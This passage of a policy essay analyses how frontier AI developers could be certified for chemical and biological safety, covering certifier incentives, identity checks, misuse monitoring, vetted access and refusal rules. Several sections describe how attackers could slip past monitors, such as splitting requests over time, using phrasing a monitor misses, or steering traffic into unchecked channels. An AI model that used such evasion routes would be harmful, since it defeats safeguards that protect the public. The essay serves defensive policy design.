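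A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date and how it would order faults to be fixed. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for the assessments themselves.

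The bill defines an adequate result in general terms. A developer's precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that the model gives non-public help with a CBRN weapon and so contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The bill does not specifically mention CBRN refusal or monitored access. An IVO could require both, or it could pass a very useful model with weaker safeguards because the benefits are so large. Two IVOs could disagree about this in good faith, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

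The grounds for revoking a licence are the strongest part of the design. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if technology had made its methods obsolete, or if it failed in its other duties. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of safety, unless it could show that it had found the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. A lenient IVO would have no such record, so the rule gives certifiers a reason to document the faults they find.

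Developers would also find it hard to hide that news, because the IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary may order another assessment at any time to reproduce or check the findings. Developers that break these rules face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

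The bill sets stricter financial rules for the yearly audits than for IVOs. An auditor and a large developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding to regulations. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on the IVO market. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Comptroller General would use this report to examine how independent IVOs are and recommend ways to keep them independent.

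The same summary lists California's 2025 frontier AI law and Illinois's audit law among the targets of the bill's limits on state regulation. If passed, the bill would probably block the compulsory verification that California's roadmap recommends. Supporters of strict certification therefore have to decide whether they trust the federal government or the states to write the standards.

### Accredited laboratories

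The Johns Hopkins researchers who see certification as a benchmark for reasonable care would separate the two jobs more cleanly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write standards for biosecurity. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose laboratory accreditation programme would decide which outside bodies were competent to assess developers against those standards. Certifiers could then compete on price and speed but could not set the pass mark. The proposal explicitly covers biological risk, and CAISI would decide whether its standards required monitored access, refusal of particular queries, or both.

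NIST already does something similar for encryption products sold to the federal government. A manufacturer chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it to test the product against a published standard. The laboratory sends its report to an office run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart, and that office reviews the report and issues the certificate. Because government staff see every result, they can more easily spot a lenient laboratory. But the review has been slow, with waits sometimes longer than a year, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period.

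Encryption also suits this treatment better than weapons queries do. A laboratory can run an encryption routine on known inputs and check the outputs against the correct ones. There is no agreed list of correct answers to borderline questions about virology, and publishing one would help attackers. CAISI would therefore have to keep part of its standard secret, and accreditation would have to cover whether a certifier can be trusted with that part.

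### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The White House accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 has much closer deadlines than any of these. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

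Oddly, each company will have picked its auditor a month before anyone knows what the auditor has to check. The accord is also voluntary, so the public has no obvious remedy if a company picks badly. The January standards will determine whether the accord covers monitored access or CBRN refusal. They could treat these as internal controls, or they could cover only matters such as who signs off a release.

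During 2026, people in the AI industry have also discussed setting up an industry standards body, but they have not settled which safeguards it would require. A successful precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors grade every plant, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Operators accept this partly because a federal regulator backs the institute and partly because they all pay into a common compensation pool if one of them has a serious accident. AI companies share no such pool. A company with good safeguards might still want to discipline a careless rival, for fear that one disaster would bring harsh regulation for everyone, but it would not have to compensate the rival's victims.

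### The European code of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to naming the two criteria. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission approved it in August 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign must assess CBRN risk for each of these models. The chapter's examples of suitable safeguards include filtering and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and restricting API access to vetted users.

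These are examples, however, and a company may choose other safeguards if it can justify them. It also sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk. The code requires independent outside evaluators in most cases, but the company selects and pays them, and it may proceed without them if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. No public body accredits evaluators for this purpose.

The Commission makes up for some of this by judging the companies itself, so a company with a friendly evaluator still has to satisfy the regulator. Following the code, which Meta declined to sign, is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code doesn't protect companies from claims by victims, so the benefit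 of signing is mostly an easier relationship with the Commission.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who approves the certifier | Who pays | Who can revoke approval | Monitored access or CBRN refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Mostly the IVO | State agency | Assessed company | State agency | Names neither |
| California roadmap (recommendation) | State | Left to legislation | Left to legislation | Left to legislation | Left to the baseline standards |
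| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary sets minimum, IVO proposes tests | Under Secretary | Developer | Under Secretary | Names CBRN harm but neither safeguard |
| Johns Hopkins design (proposal) | CAISI | NIST's laboratory programme | Developer, if NIST's usual practice applies | NIST's laboratory programme | Covers biosecurity, details left to CAISI |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Standards due January 2027 | Companies pick their own | Company | No known procedure | Left to the January standards |
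| EU code (voluntary, backed by law) | Expert drafters and the Commission | Companies pick their own | Company | No accreditation to revoke | Names both, as examples |

### The most lenient certifier

In every row where the payer is known, the company being assessed pays, and nobody else chooses its certifier. Developers will be tempted to hire the least demanding one. This can undermine certification even without bribery, because strict certifiers lose customers to lenient ones.

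Car inspections show the effect on a large scale. In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Although the law fixed the standard, competition weakened it in practice because garages had discretion in how they ran the test.

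A second danger is that the companies with the most to hide will be the keenest to get certified. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined this problem at TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other popular sites in the sample. TRUSTe did little to verify what its members told it, so dubious sites could get a seal easily, and they gained more from it than well-known sites did. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had stricter requirements, were slightly better than average.

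AI certification could attract the wrong companies in the same way. A developer with weak safeguards expects more lawsuits, so it gains more from legal protection and will be the first to apply if the criteria are easy to meet.

The nearest legal precedent is the safe harbour in American children's privacy law, which relies on private certifiers. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves private programmes whose rules protect children at least as well as its own. A website that joins a programme and follows its rules is treated as complying with the FTC's rules. The website chooses and pays the programme, which must review each member every year.

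The FTC approved its first programme in 2001 but did not remove one for poor supervision until 2021, when it removed Aristotle International's after warning that the company might not be monitoring its members properly. TRUSTe, which ran another approved programme, settled FTC charges in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised yearly reviews across its privacy seals between 2006 and 2013. It paid $200,000 and stayed in business, and in 2017 it paid New York State $100,000 over inadequate checks on children's websites. *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes et al., 2018) tested 5,855 free children's apps and found little sign that those from certified developers treated children's data any better than the rest.

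This record is bad, but frontier AI differs from websites in ways that could make certification either more or less reliable. A privacy seal cost little, covered thousands of small companies and attracted little attention when it failed. An AI certifier would assess perhaps half a dozen of the most closely watched companies in the world. Defenders of private auditing argue that auditors stay honest to protect their reputations, and the Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen had thousands of clients and could risk losing one, whereas a certifier with only two AI developers as clients would lose half its income if one left.

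Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to keep a certifier honest, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a certifier earns $10 million a year from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points. Honesty then costs it an expected $2 million. Suppose a lenient report adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the certifier's whole business, worth $100 million. Leniency then costs it an expected $100,000, so a certifier that cared only about money would be lenient. If the government repeated one assessment in ten and closed any certifier it caught being lenient, leniency would cost an expected $10 million, more than honesty.

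### Ways to keep certifiers honest

The best evidence for a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Some plants kept the ordinary system and chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors partly for accuracy.

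Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates; the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot separate the effects of random assignment and repeat measurements. It does show that members of the same profession, under the same legal limits, reported much more honestly when the plants no longer controlled auditors' income.

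Assigning certifiers would be harder in AI. A random draw could send a team of software specialists to judge a model's biology safeguards, and few organisations have the expertise and security clearances to do the whole job. If the scheme is voluntary, developers who want to choose their own certifier can also stay out. Politics may be the greatest obstacle. Issuers of complex debt shopped for good ratings before the financial crisis, and in 2010 the US Senate voted to have an official board assign the agencies that rate such debt. The final law ordered a study first, and regulators have never set up the board.

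The funding rules need smaller changes. SB 813 bans payment by results, which stops the crudest abuse, but the certifier still hopes to be hired again. The car inspections show why that matters, since garages were paid whether a car passed or failed but still wanted repeat business. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations and on outside assessors the companies selected, and it proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse paid the certifiers, a developer could no longer punish an honest report by withholding the next fee. It could still punish the certifier by hiring a different one, unless the clearinghouse also controlled appointments or fixed them for several years.

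Another remedy is to let victims sue a careless certifier. The FRONTIER Act instead gives IVOs near-total immunity, presumably because few firms would risk ruin for an assessor's fee. The European scandal over PIP breast implants shows that liability is an uncertain remedy. The French manufacturer used cheap industrial silicone, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system year after year. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the products, though it must act if it has evidence of a problem. French courts later found TÜV liable, and German courts did not. A certifier also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, which would be very little compared with the harm from a biological attack. In the invented example, adding liability to the loss of its business would not make the certifier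 any more careful.

Losing a licence is a more practical threat to a certifier if it can happen before a disaster. Under Ball's proposal, the certifier's customers would also lose their legal protection. But a regulator might hesitate to strip protection from half the industry over one bad assessment, and the FTC took twenty years to remove a programme when much less was at stake. The FRONTIER Act's power to order repeat assessments may therefore be more useful than its power to revoke, provided the Under Secretary uses it routinely, though the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments.

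Minimum standards limit how lenient a certifier can be. They help most when they are specific, because a certifier can interpret a duty to "mitigate CBRN risk" generously but has less discretion over a required test with a pass mark. Specific standards are also more rigid, which is why Ball, Hadfield and Clark all want certifiers to compete over methods. A government could set the required result and the test for it, and let developers decide how to achieve it.

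The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, covers state and federal bills, executive action and industry plans in its explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The group's own conditions are broader. Its earlier report by Miranda Bogen, *Assessing AI* (2025), argues that an assessment needs a clear purpose, and that its scope and the assessor's independence must suit that purpose. For example, a company's own testers may be the best people to find a fault quickly, and an assessor the company hired may be good enough to advise it on repairs.

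By those conditions, a safe-harbour certificate needs an unusually independent assessor, because its purpose is to limit the rights of people who had no part in choosing the assessor. Its scope must also match the legal claims it blocks. If the certificate protects a company from lawsuits over chemical and biological attacks, an audit of who approves new releases is too narrow. The assessor has to examine whether the company can spot a dangerous customer and whether its model refuses that customer's questions. The standard has to define both tests in terms that rival certifiers would apply the same way.

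## The access criterion: knowing users, recording traffic and acting on misuse

To spot a dangerous customer, a host has to connect a worrying request with a person and with that person's other requests. In the imagined case, the man who attacked the railway station would have faced several of Larkspur's checks before the model helped him, and a certifier could test each one. No law yet sets pass marks for these checks, so any thresholds are only illustrative.

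### Opening an account

A weak sign-up check confirms that somebody controls an email address or a payment card, while a strong one compares a government document with a live photograph of the person holding it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a strong check run by an outside company, Persona. Users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. But Anthropic uses the check only for "a few use cases", such as when someone tries to access certain capabilities. Anthropic has not said what share of users will face it, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

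A host can't rely on the model to check who the users are. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of its models. A user who types that they work on vaccines has given no evidence of it, so the host has to get evidence from outside the conversation.

Certification could require identity documents from everyone who uses the looser biology and chemistry settings, but only an email address from people who want help with an essay. The certifier could test this check by sending in applicants with false identities and counting how many are approved, with a reasonable limit being perhaps two in a hundred.

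Even a perfect document check establishes only who opened the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases of misuse in which someone had stolen a business customer's login details. The customer had done nothing wrong, and only a change in how the account was used could reveal the thief.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department unintentionally tested how well one host knew its users when it ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The government was reacting to reports that people could get round Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls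 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would have needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time (ERP Today, *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*), so it shut off both models for everyone. At Anthropic's request, Amazon's cloud service also withdrew them from "all users in all regions", LBC reported. On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

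The test was harsh, because ninety minutes is very little time and nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is planning an attack. A host could know its customers' employers and research in detail without ever having asked about their citizenship. Still, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, and its only dependable control was to turn the models off. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) describes a near-total absence of identity infrastructure around the most advanced models. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect nationality and citizenship data.

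In a more useful drill, a certifier could name a university whose logins have supposedly leaked and time how long Larkspur takes to suspend every account there that can use the biology settings. The score would count both the accounts Larkspur missed and the unrelated accounts it suspended by mistake, so a company could not pass by switching off the whole service.

### Users behind another company's app

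Suppose the attacker uses a chemistry tutoring app instead of signing up with Larkspur. The app's maker sends students' questions to Larkspur's API, so Larkspur sees thousands of students as a single customer. If it suspends that customer, it cuts off all of them.

OpenAI deals with this through a "safety identifier", a code that the app's maker attaches to each request to show which user sent it. The maker can produce the code by scrambling the user's email address, so OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it permanently blocks that user's code. Its guidance for developers says it may currently restrict or block codes linked to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

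The scheme has two large weaknesses. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them. A blocked user can also get a new identifier by registering with the app under another email address, so OpenAI asks app makers to stop blocked users from returning. Certification could partly address these weaknesses by requiring a minimum share of API requests, perhaps 95%, to carry a stable identifier, and by requiring app makers to check users' identities themselves before offering the restricted biology settings. The certifier could then pick some identifiers at random and ask the app makers which users they belong to.

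Companies can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. Under the rules Anthropic introduced in June, its policies for its most capable models apply on all of these platforms (Anthropic's *Covered Models*). But when customers use Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained records stay in Amazon's or Google's systems, which may make it harder to notice that accounts on two platforms belong to the same person. A certificate should therefore report each channel separately and leave out any channel where the host can't see warnings or suspend a user. Otherwise, a developer could get its own website certified and sell most of its access through a reseller that monitors very little.

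### Single requests and longer patterns

Once the attacker has access, software screens each request before the model's answer reaches him. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs extra checks. This screening can stop an openly dangerous request, but a patient attacker will try to make his requests look ordinary. He might ask about an industrial chemical in March and about crowds at a railway station in April, and neither question would look very suspicious unless someone read them together.

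Slower monitoring looks for such connections across an account's history, or across several accounts that seem to belong together. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks consist of hundreds of small variations on one request, and some larger campaigns become visible only across many requests. Software can find these patterns only if the host keeps the text for a while. Anthropic keeps requests and answers for its most capable models for 30 days by default, then deletes them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires otherwise. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, with similar exceptions (OpenAI). Google's published policy for its Gemini API in 2025 gave a period of 55 days.

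Thirty days is short for a weapons project. The 2025 laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so a 30-day log would have held at most about half of the participants' work at any time. Keeping everything for a year would solve this but greatly reduce users' privacy. As a compromise, the host could delete ordinary text after 30 days but keep a short record of each account's risk scores for a year. The monitoring software could then detect in June that an account had also looked suspicious in March. Because investigators could no longer read the March requests, the host should also keep the text of anything it flags.

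The certificate should also list the share of traffic that each kind of monitoring covers. A host could truthfully report that it screens 100% of requests live while checking only 60% of them for patterns over time. A patient attacker would look for a way to get their requests into the 40% that isn't checked for those patterns.

### Why most alarms are false

Very few people try to make weapons, so they are hard to pick out even with a good detector. Suppose a host has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to people planning an attack, and its detector flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It finds 90 attackers but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts belong to an attacker.

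If the host banned every account it flagged, more than 99% of the bans would be mistakes. Further review can prevent most of these mistakes. Suppose a slower, more expensive system reads the full history of each flagged account, keeping 90% of the attackers on the list and clearing 99% of the innocent users. Trained people then investigate the remaining accounts, keeping 90% of the attackers among them and clearing 98% of the innocent users.

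| After this stage | Attackers still on the list | Innocent users still on the list | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second system reads the account history | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| People investigate | 73 | 2 | 97% |

The host can now act on its list with some confidence, but it has missed 27 attackers instead of 10. It could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for keeping someone on the list after review, but more innocent people would then stay on it too. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the later stages make different mistakes from the first. A virologist whose questions trigger the detector may well trigger the next system too. Later stages help most when they use new information, such as a confirmed employer or an explanation from the user.

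A false-alarm rate of 0.1% on a certificate would mean very little unless the certificate also gave the period over which flags are counted. If the first detector produces its 10,000 flags each month and people spend 20 minutes reading each one, the host needs about 21 full-time reviewers. If it produces that many every day, the host needs several hundred.

A detection rate is also informative only alongside a false-alarm rate, since a detector that flagged everyone would catch every attacker. The certifier should therefore fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure what share of attackers the system finds. Almost all flags are false, so the host can estimate the false-alarm rate from the share of all accounts it flags. To measure detection, the certifier could open accounts that imitate slow weapons projects. If it opened 50 and the host found 45, the measured rate would be 90%, but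 the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Narrowing that range would require several hundred accounts, each with a believable history.

Real enforcement happens on the same scale as the example. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In that period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. The reversals were less than 0.4% of all bans, but that isn't an error rate, because most banned users never appealed and an innocent person may have gone to a competitor instead. Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including opening one from a country it does not serve (Anthropic). Its totals don't show how many bans involved weapons, so a certifier would need those cases counted separately.

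### Review, suspension and report

Flagged conversations can contain medical or business secrets, so a host has to control who reads them. Anthropic says none of its staff can by default read the conversations it retains for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. OpenAI also used software and human reviewers in 2025, when it described disrupting more than 40 networks of accounts (Dataconomy (2025)). Most of what the companies have published about misuse concerns hacking, fraud and propaganda. The five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are a rare exception.

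Suspension can be slow when the account belongs to a business. Under the process OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The delay is reasonable for a tutoring company that needs time to find one dangerous student, but much less so when the organisation itself is the danger, because the email warns the attacker and leaves him a week to work.

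Certifiers could use the planted accounts to measure the time from the first harmful request to suspension. They should also count the harmful answers each account received before it was suspended, because an automated program can send thousands of requests in an hour. A host might have to suspend nine in ten of the planted accounts within 24 hours of the first clear warning, including at weekends. While reviewers decide, the host could pause only the account's biology and chemistry features, so that an innocent researcher would lose a day's work rather than the whole account.

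After confirming a case of misuse, the host has to decide whether to tell the authorities. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. Most came from software that matches uploads against known images. Weapons planning has no comparable list of known files, and services have no similar general duty to report it. Federal privacy law does let online services voluntarily disclose customers' messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, although courts have not settled how that law applies to chatbots.

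The certificate could fill this gap by requiring the host to name a contact at the FBI or its national equivalent and to report a confirmed weapons case within a day. Larkspur would not have known the attacker's real name, but it could have handed over his messages, payment records and internet addresses, which is more than the police usually have before an attack.

### Vetted access for life scientists

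Strict monitoring burdens biologists and chemists most, because their normal work looks suspicious. A 2024 proposal suggested serving them through a separate model. The developer would remove the riskiest biology from its main model's training data and offer a second model that had this knowledge through its own endpoint, a separate address for sending requests. Users of that endpoint would have to show a passport or similar identification and pay perhaps five times the normal price, to cover the cost of close monitoring. Software would check every exchange, experts would read the most suspicious ones, and the developer would ban anyone it caught misusing the model and refer them to the FBI.

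The proposal rests on the idea that making a weapon takes many requests, so monitoring can catch an attacker even if it misses most of them. Suppose it has a 5% chance of catching any one harmful request. An attacker who needs 100 of them would have a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of getting away with them all, or about 0.6%, so the developer would catch him about 99.4% of the time.

This works only if each request gives the monitor an independent chance to catch the attacker. If he finds a way of writing that the monitor always misses, sending more requests doesn't raise his risk of being caught. He might also need fewer answers, since a more capable model can put more help into each one. With ten requests, the chance of catching him falls to 40%. The same arithmetic applies to honest users. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests at random, a biologist who sends 1,000 of them has a 63%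 chance of at least one flag. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not an automatic ban.

The 2024 proposal includes a test that a certifier could adopt almost unchanged. If a team of biology and AI experts who know the general design of the defences makes about 50 varied harmful requests, the developer should be very likely to notice.

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer versions of this arrangement. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets organisations apply to use its general models for biology with fewer restrictions. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe research that fits their institution's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dangerous insiders and a named person who oversees access. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can suspend access whenever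 it sees fit. The customer also agrees to pay OpenAI's costs if a third party wins damages over use that broke the terms. These terms move part of OpenAI's legal risk onto its customers without reducing what victims can claim, but a small laboratory could never pay the damages from a catastrophe.

OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to organisations that pass a further review. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), they must do legitimate research, work to improve human health, and have strong security. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026)).

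Anthropic gives vetted researchers access to its Mythos models through a Life Sciences Verification Program, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In August, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to set up access for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. Everyone else had to use weaker models for professional biology because Fable blocked such work.

Unlike these programmes, the 2024 proposal removed the dangerous knowledge from the main model, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would find little of it. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use all of Mythos's knowledge. The vetting therefore protects the public only as well as those safeguards do.

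Vetting makes monitoring easier. Suppose the restricted service has 20,000 accounts and the identity check keeps out all but 10 of the 100 attackers. The detector from the earlier example would now flag 9 attackers and about 20 innocent users, so nearly a third of its flags would be correct. But specialists probably set off more false alarms than the general public. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of these users, there would be 200 false flags, and only about 4% of all flags would be correct.

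A person's job doesn't prove that their intentions are good. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before he could stand trial. His credentials would have made him an ideal applicant for vetted access, so a certificate should require at least as much monitoring of vetted users as of everyone else.

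### Contracts under which the host keeps nothing

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep their data. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider checks each request and then discards it. Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, saying it could not detect the most serious misuse without records. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that some customers could not accept the change and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models.

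OpenAI, by contrast, promised in August to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the text on its own servers, and OpenAI's software searches it for patterns. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, while the customer sees the full alert (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers.

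The two designs differ in who receives the alerts. OpenAI gets a signal it can use to suspend an account. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if the customer ignores them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now find staff to handle the alerts. A large bank probably has a team for this, but a five-person biotechnology company may have nobody, or the person who reads the alerts may be the one who caused them.

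A certificate could accept either system if serious flags reached someone other than the customer. The host would have to receive at least the category and severity of each serious flag, and suspend access if the customer failed to give a satisfactory answer within a day. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. From then on, its staff can read what its classifiers flag. This power is useful, but the notice also warns a customer who is misusing the model.

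Coverage still had a gap in November because Anthropic's new system was not yet generally available, and some eligible customers could use its latest models with zero retention while they waited. Their traffic was still screened live, but nobody could search it later for patterns over longer periods. A certifier would have to treat that traffic as unmonitored for this purpose, however trustworthy the customers were.

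### Privacy and cost

The strongest argument against this monitoring also comes from the base-rate example. To find 90 attackers, the host's first detector flags 10,000 innocent people, and strangers will read the conversations of some of them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. If they think someone may be reading, some will stop asking, and a student may avoid a legitimate question about toxins. Identity checks add another risk, because a company that holds millions of passport scans is an attractive target for thieves. ID Tech Wire notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating identity data with vendors, and that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 partly over such worries.

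Defenders of monitoring can answer that software does nearly all of the reading and that later stages clear most people before a human sees anything, which reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the customer stores it, and a government could later order the same software to look for something else. A certificate could limit this danger by making privacy a condition too. It could forbid the host to use monitoring data for advertising or training, and require it to log every human reading and answer banned users' appeals within a fixed time. Restricting document checks to the riskiest features would spare most people from them.

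Large companies can bear the costs of monitoring more easily. A host needs about five full-time staff to keep one reviewer on duty around the clock. At $150,000 each, they cost $750,000 a year, which is a small expense for OpenAI but 15% of the income of a host that earns $5 million. Small hosts could share a monitoring company, or offer only models that give no meaningful help with weapons. Strict monitoring also drives away some honest customers. If a host wrongly suspends a biologist's account, the biologist may move to a competitor that asks fewer questions, and that competitor can stay outside the scheme because certification is voluntary.

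Exempting small hosts from the rules would be a mistake, because a start-up that hosts a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 needs someone available around the clock to respond to alerts just as much as Anthropic does.

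## The refusal criterion: which CBRN queries to block, and how

Monitoring may take weeks to catch an attacker, while the model answers each question within seconds, so a certificate also needs a rule about which requests the model must refuse. That rule is hard to write because most of the knowledge behind a chemical or biological weapon also has peaceful uses.

### General science, dual-use detail and weapons help

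A workable definition would sort requests into three groups by how directly the answer helps someone make or use a weapon. General science is textbook material, such as how nerves signal to muscles or why some atoms are unstable. Dual-use detail is practical knowledge that scientists need and an attacker could also use, such as how to rescue a cell culture that has stopped growing. Operational weapons help is advice on obtaining, making, strengthening or spreading a particular agent. A certificate would presumably require the model to explain general science and refuse operational help, but most of the disagreement is about dual-use detail.

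*Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), makes a division of this kind for chemical weapons. Its examples of permitted topics include high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals, while its restricted examples include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

The refusal criterion needs a list of restricted chemicals, and governments already have several. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals, and the United States keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. But chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, is on none of the schedules because industry uses it in enormous quantities. The convention still covers it, since any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody intends it for a prohibited purpose.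 A refusal rule based only on the schedules might have missed the man who attacked the railway station.

A model has no direct access to a user's intent, and the wording of a query is a poor guide to it. A history essay about the Black Death may use the word "plague" in every paragraph, while a dangerous request for help with a failed experiment may not name any organism. A user's stated intent is little better without outside evidence. The context of the query helps more. For example, a question about which cleaning products people shouldn't store together looks like household safety, but it would look different after ten messages about a hated neighbour. However, an attacker can leave those messages out, and a novelist may have good reason to include them.

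Knowing the user's purpose would not always be enough to tell safe steps from dangerous ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A filter that blocks every dangerous step will therefore block some medical research.

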